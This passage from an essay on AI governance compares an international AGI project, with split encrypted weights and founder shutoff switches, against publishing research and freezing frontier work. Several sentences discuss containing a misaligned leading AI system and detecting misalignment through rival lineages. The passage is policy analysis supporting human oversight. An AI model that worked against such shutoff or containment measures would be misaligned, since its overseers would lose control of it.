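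Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively supports a monopoly of a different kind. Nine founding countries, including the United States, would ban frontier training outside a joint project. The project could slow down at a dangerous moment, and its weights would be easier to protect because each founding country would hold only an encrypted part. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could not make them alone. Every founder could also switch off the project's data centres. That would help against an ambitious government or a misaligned system, but there would still be no rival lineage to help detect misalignment. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

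Better protection for weights makes rogue populations less likely, but it can lengthen the leader's lead, which makes a misaligned leader harder to contain. Plan A would instead have companies publish their research, which should keep developers closer together and make them easier to check. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader objected that the published techniques could make existing open models dangerously capable. Another pointed out that publication cannot be undone, so uncertainty about the best policy is a reason to prefer plans that people can amend later.

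Some structural changes are much easier to reverse than others. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* describes cooperative development between countries as the most flexible approach, because the countries can tighten limits step by step, up to a moratorium. A country that has tried to win a decisive lead will find it far harder to return to cooperation, since its rivals will have started racing too.

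Even a successful limit on the number of lineages may not last. *Introducing Plan A* warns that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a model that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only the hardware of a university laboratory. Governments could then no longer find everyone able to train a dangerous model. If chip factories kept expanding during a long freeze on frontier AI research, the race that followed could therefore be faster and involve more developers than the one the freeze stopped. Another reader of *AI 2040* suggested also limiting chip production and research during a freeze, to give countries more time to renegotiate if the agreement collapsed.
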